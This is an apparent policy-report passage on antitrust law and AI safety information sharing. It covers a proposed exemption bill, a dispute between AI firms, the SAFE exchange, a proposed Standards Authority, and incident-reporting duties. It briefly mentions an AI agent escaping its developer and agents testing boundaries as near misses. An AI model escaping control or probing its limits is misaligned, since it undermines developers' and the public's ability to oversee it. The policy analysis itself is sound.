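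Felstead proposed in 2025 that Congress pass a law modelled on those that already protect information sharing and joint research, or that the antitrust agencies issue guidance under their existing powers. Guidance is quicker, but it doesn't stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. The existing law on joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, relies on formal notification, which suits a planned project better than a call between two engineers about a new jailbreak.

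### The precedent in cybersecurity

Companies had similar fears about sharing information about cyber threats. In 2014 the agencies declared that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing. Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which states that private organisations do not violate antitrust law by exchanging certain threat information, or by helping one another, for cybersecurity purposes. The Act also protects them from some other lawsuits over sharing.

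Legal protection did not produce much sharing by itself. The Act was already in force in 2017 and 2018, but hardly any participants in the government's free threat feed contributed to it in those years. Contributing was not a condition of access.

The protection is also temporary, so a company that builds a sharing programme around a law like this has to plan for losing it. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it to 11 December 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that it has already lapsed twice. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate had not begun to debate its own version by early November. Senator Rand Paul,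 who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a similar exemption for AI, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would cover six kinds of risk, including theft by hostile states, help with building weapons, and loss of human control over AI. Companies could share information and assist each other on these risks in good faith. They could also agree to delay a model if they first notified the DOJ in writing. The bill would not protect exchanges of price or cost information.

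The exemption would be a defence that a company has to prove in court, so it would not prevent a lawsuit. The company would have to show that it shared for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk, with at most an insubstantial part of its action serving any other purpose. That could be hard to show for firms like those in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, which share security information partly because it reduces price competition. The bill also leaves other legal risks in place, so a developer that told its rivals about an escaped agent could still face claims from customers, investors or a state attorney general.

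An antitrust exemption would make sharing the risk-dominant choice in Game C, the Stag Hunt from the first section, if it cut the cost of sharing by more than 0.5. In Game A, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cut would have to exceed 1. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, quoted by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), says that without the legal risk, companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". If companies still shared little after an exemption passed, antitrust was probably not the main obstacle.

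### The dispute of September 2026

The companies disagree about whether they need an exemption. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to consider one that would let competitors work together on safety, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. Lawyers had warned that a coordinated slowdown by the leading laboratories could count as a restriction of output.

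OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company saw no need for a waiver. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been talking for several weeks. It also reports that Lehane cited the airline industry as a precedent for competitors helping one another on safety.

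Amodei and Lehane may each be right about different activities. The companies can probably exchange warnings and discuss testing standards under current law, as Lehane suggests. An agreement to slow down is much harder to defend, and slowing down was the main purpose of Amodei's essay.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, objected to the whole approach, arguing that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could help them preserve their lead by letting them set rules and standards for everyone else. Some lawmakers and regulators had similar doubts about an antitrust waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the Trump administration used that phrase for the companies' request.

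Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has an interest in the outcome too. But his objection identifies a real conflict between remedies. Members-only access gives developers a reason to contribute because outsiders don't get the information, but it also widens the gap between leading firms and newcomers. Joint standards can do similar harm if only a large company can afford the tests they require. The objection is much weaker against an exchange that admits any developer willing to contribute, or against a warning that goes to everyone.

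It is unclear whether the exemption will become law. Claims Journal cited a person familiar with the matter who said the bill had become part of the annual defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators "had secured" it earlier in the year, before further negotiations. This suggests its place was no longer certain.

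### Two proposed bodies

Meanwhile, companies have proposed two new organisations, which would do different jobs.

| | Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | An alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, led by Nvidia | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Planned work | Collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, and turn them into guidance | Set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors |
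| Control | Independent governance, with no single company controlling the findings | The companies' own body, without government oversight |
| Latest reported state | Draft principles and an open request for proposals (August 2026) | Launch hoped for by the end of 2026 or early 2027 (September 2026) |

The details of SAFE come from Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The details of the Standards Authority come from Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, which relays a report by The Information. Neither body appears to have opened by early December 2026.

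SAFE mainly addresses the fear of exposure. A company could report a failure confidentially, and reviewers would look for lessons without assigning blame. A security specialist quoted by Infosecurity Magazine expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails to cross it never makes the news. Independent governance and broad membership also partly answer Gomez's objection.

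The draft does less to discourage free-riding. SAFE could publish tests, detection rules and guidance, which companies that share nothing could use as easily as those that contribute. It also can't grant legal immunity, and its members would still have to meet their existing legal obligations. In the airline industry, Lehane's example, US pilots send confidential reports to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reported them promptly. A private exchange can't offer this incentive because it has no penalties to waive.

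The Standards Authority would instead make companies' disclosures easier to compare. If every developer ran the same test and a certified auditor checked the results, customers could see which developers had not published theirs and would be more suspicious of them. Common definitions would also make it easier to judge whether a company had reported an incident fully. The body could start with three founders and grow, as Weber's groups did.

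It is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers, but the resemblance is limited. Most brokers that deal with the public must join FINRA, and a federal agency oversees it. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, Stan reports, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Without federal oversight, a developer that disliked the standards could stay out, and the proposal does not yet specify how the authority would punish a member that broke them. The three companies were still discussing whether the authority would test models itself, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. Gomez's criticism applies more to this body than to the other, because the market leaders would write the rules. The companies would also need to be careful about antitrust law if the standards delayed products.

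### Does a duty to report help or hinder?

Governments can also require reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. In both cases the detailed report goes to officials, and rivals learn from it only if officials pass something on.

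A duty to report incidents to the government could still reduce what a firm loses by sharing them with rivals. Suppose a firm loses 3 units by disclosing an incident, 2 of which come from admitting it to anyone. A firm that has already told the government then loses only 1 more by telling its rivals. In the five-firm game with the threat of exclusion, the smallest discount factor that sustains sharing falls from 0.375 to 0.125. Two firms could not sustain sharing at any discount factor without the duty, but with it they can if their discount factor is at least 0.5.

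A reporting law could also discourage sharing. The Frontier Model Forum expects companies to share less if what they share can trigger a reporting duty. Receiving information can be risky too. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records and found breaches it had not known about. Under a strict reporting law, a company must report such a discovery by a deadline, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that engineers not receive a rival's warning. A law could reduce this problem by giving companies credit for what they find and report after a warning.

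The evidence so far doesn't settle the question. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their breaches while SB 53 was in force, so the law did not prevent public disclosure. But Meta and Google, subject to the same law, acknowledged theirs only after press reports. These cases may also be weak evidence about mandatory reporting, because SB 53 defines critical incidents mainly by injury, death or catastrophic risk, and a break-in that hurt nobody may fall outside the definition. The Swedish study mentioned earlier concerns the quality of mandatory reports, not their effect on voluntary sharing.

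A better test may come from a 2022 US law that will require companies in critical industries to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. About 316,000 organisations may have to comply, according to an estimate in Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. Once the duty applies, researchers could see whether contributions to voluntary exchanges rise or fall. But it will not apply until the government publishes the final rules, which it has repeatedly delayed.

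Congress is considering both mandatory and voluntary incident reporting for AI. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most powerful models to report safety incidents (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A Senate bill from Mark Warner would instead create a voluntary reporting system (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The two could work together if companies had to report serious harm and could report near misses voluntarily, with a guarantee that officials would not use the near-miss reports against them.
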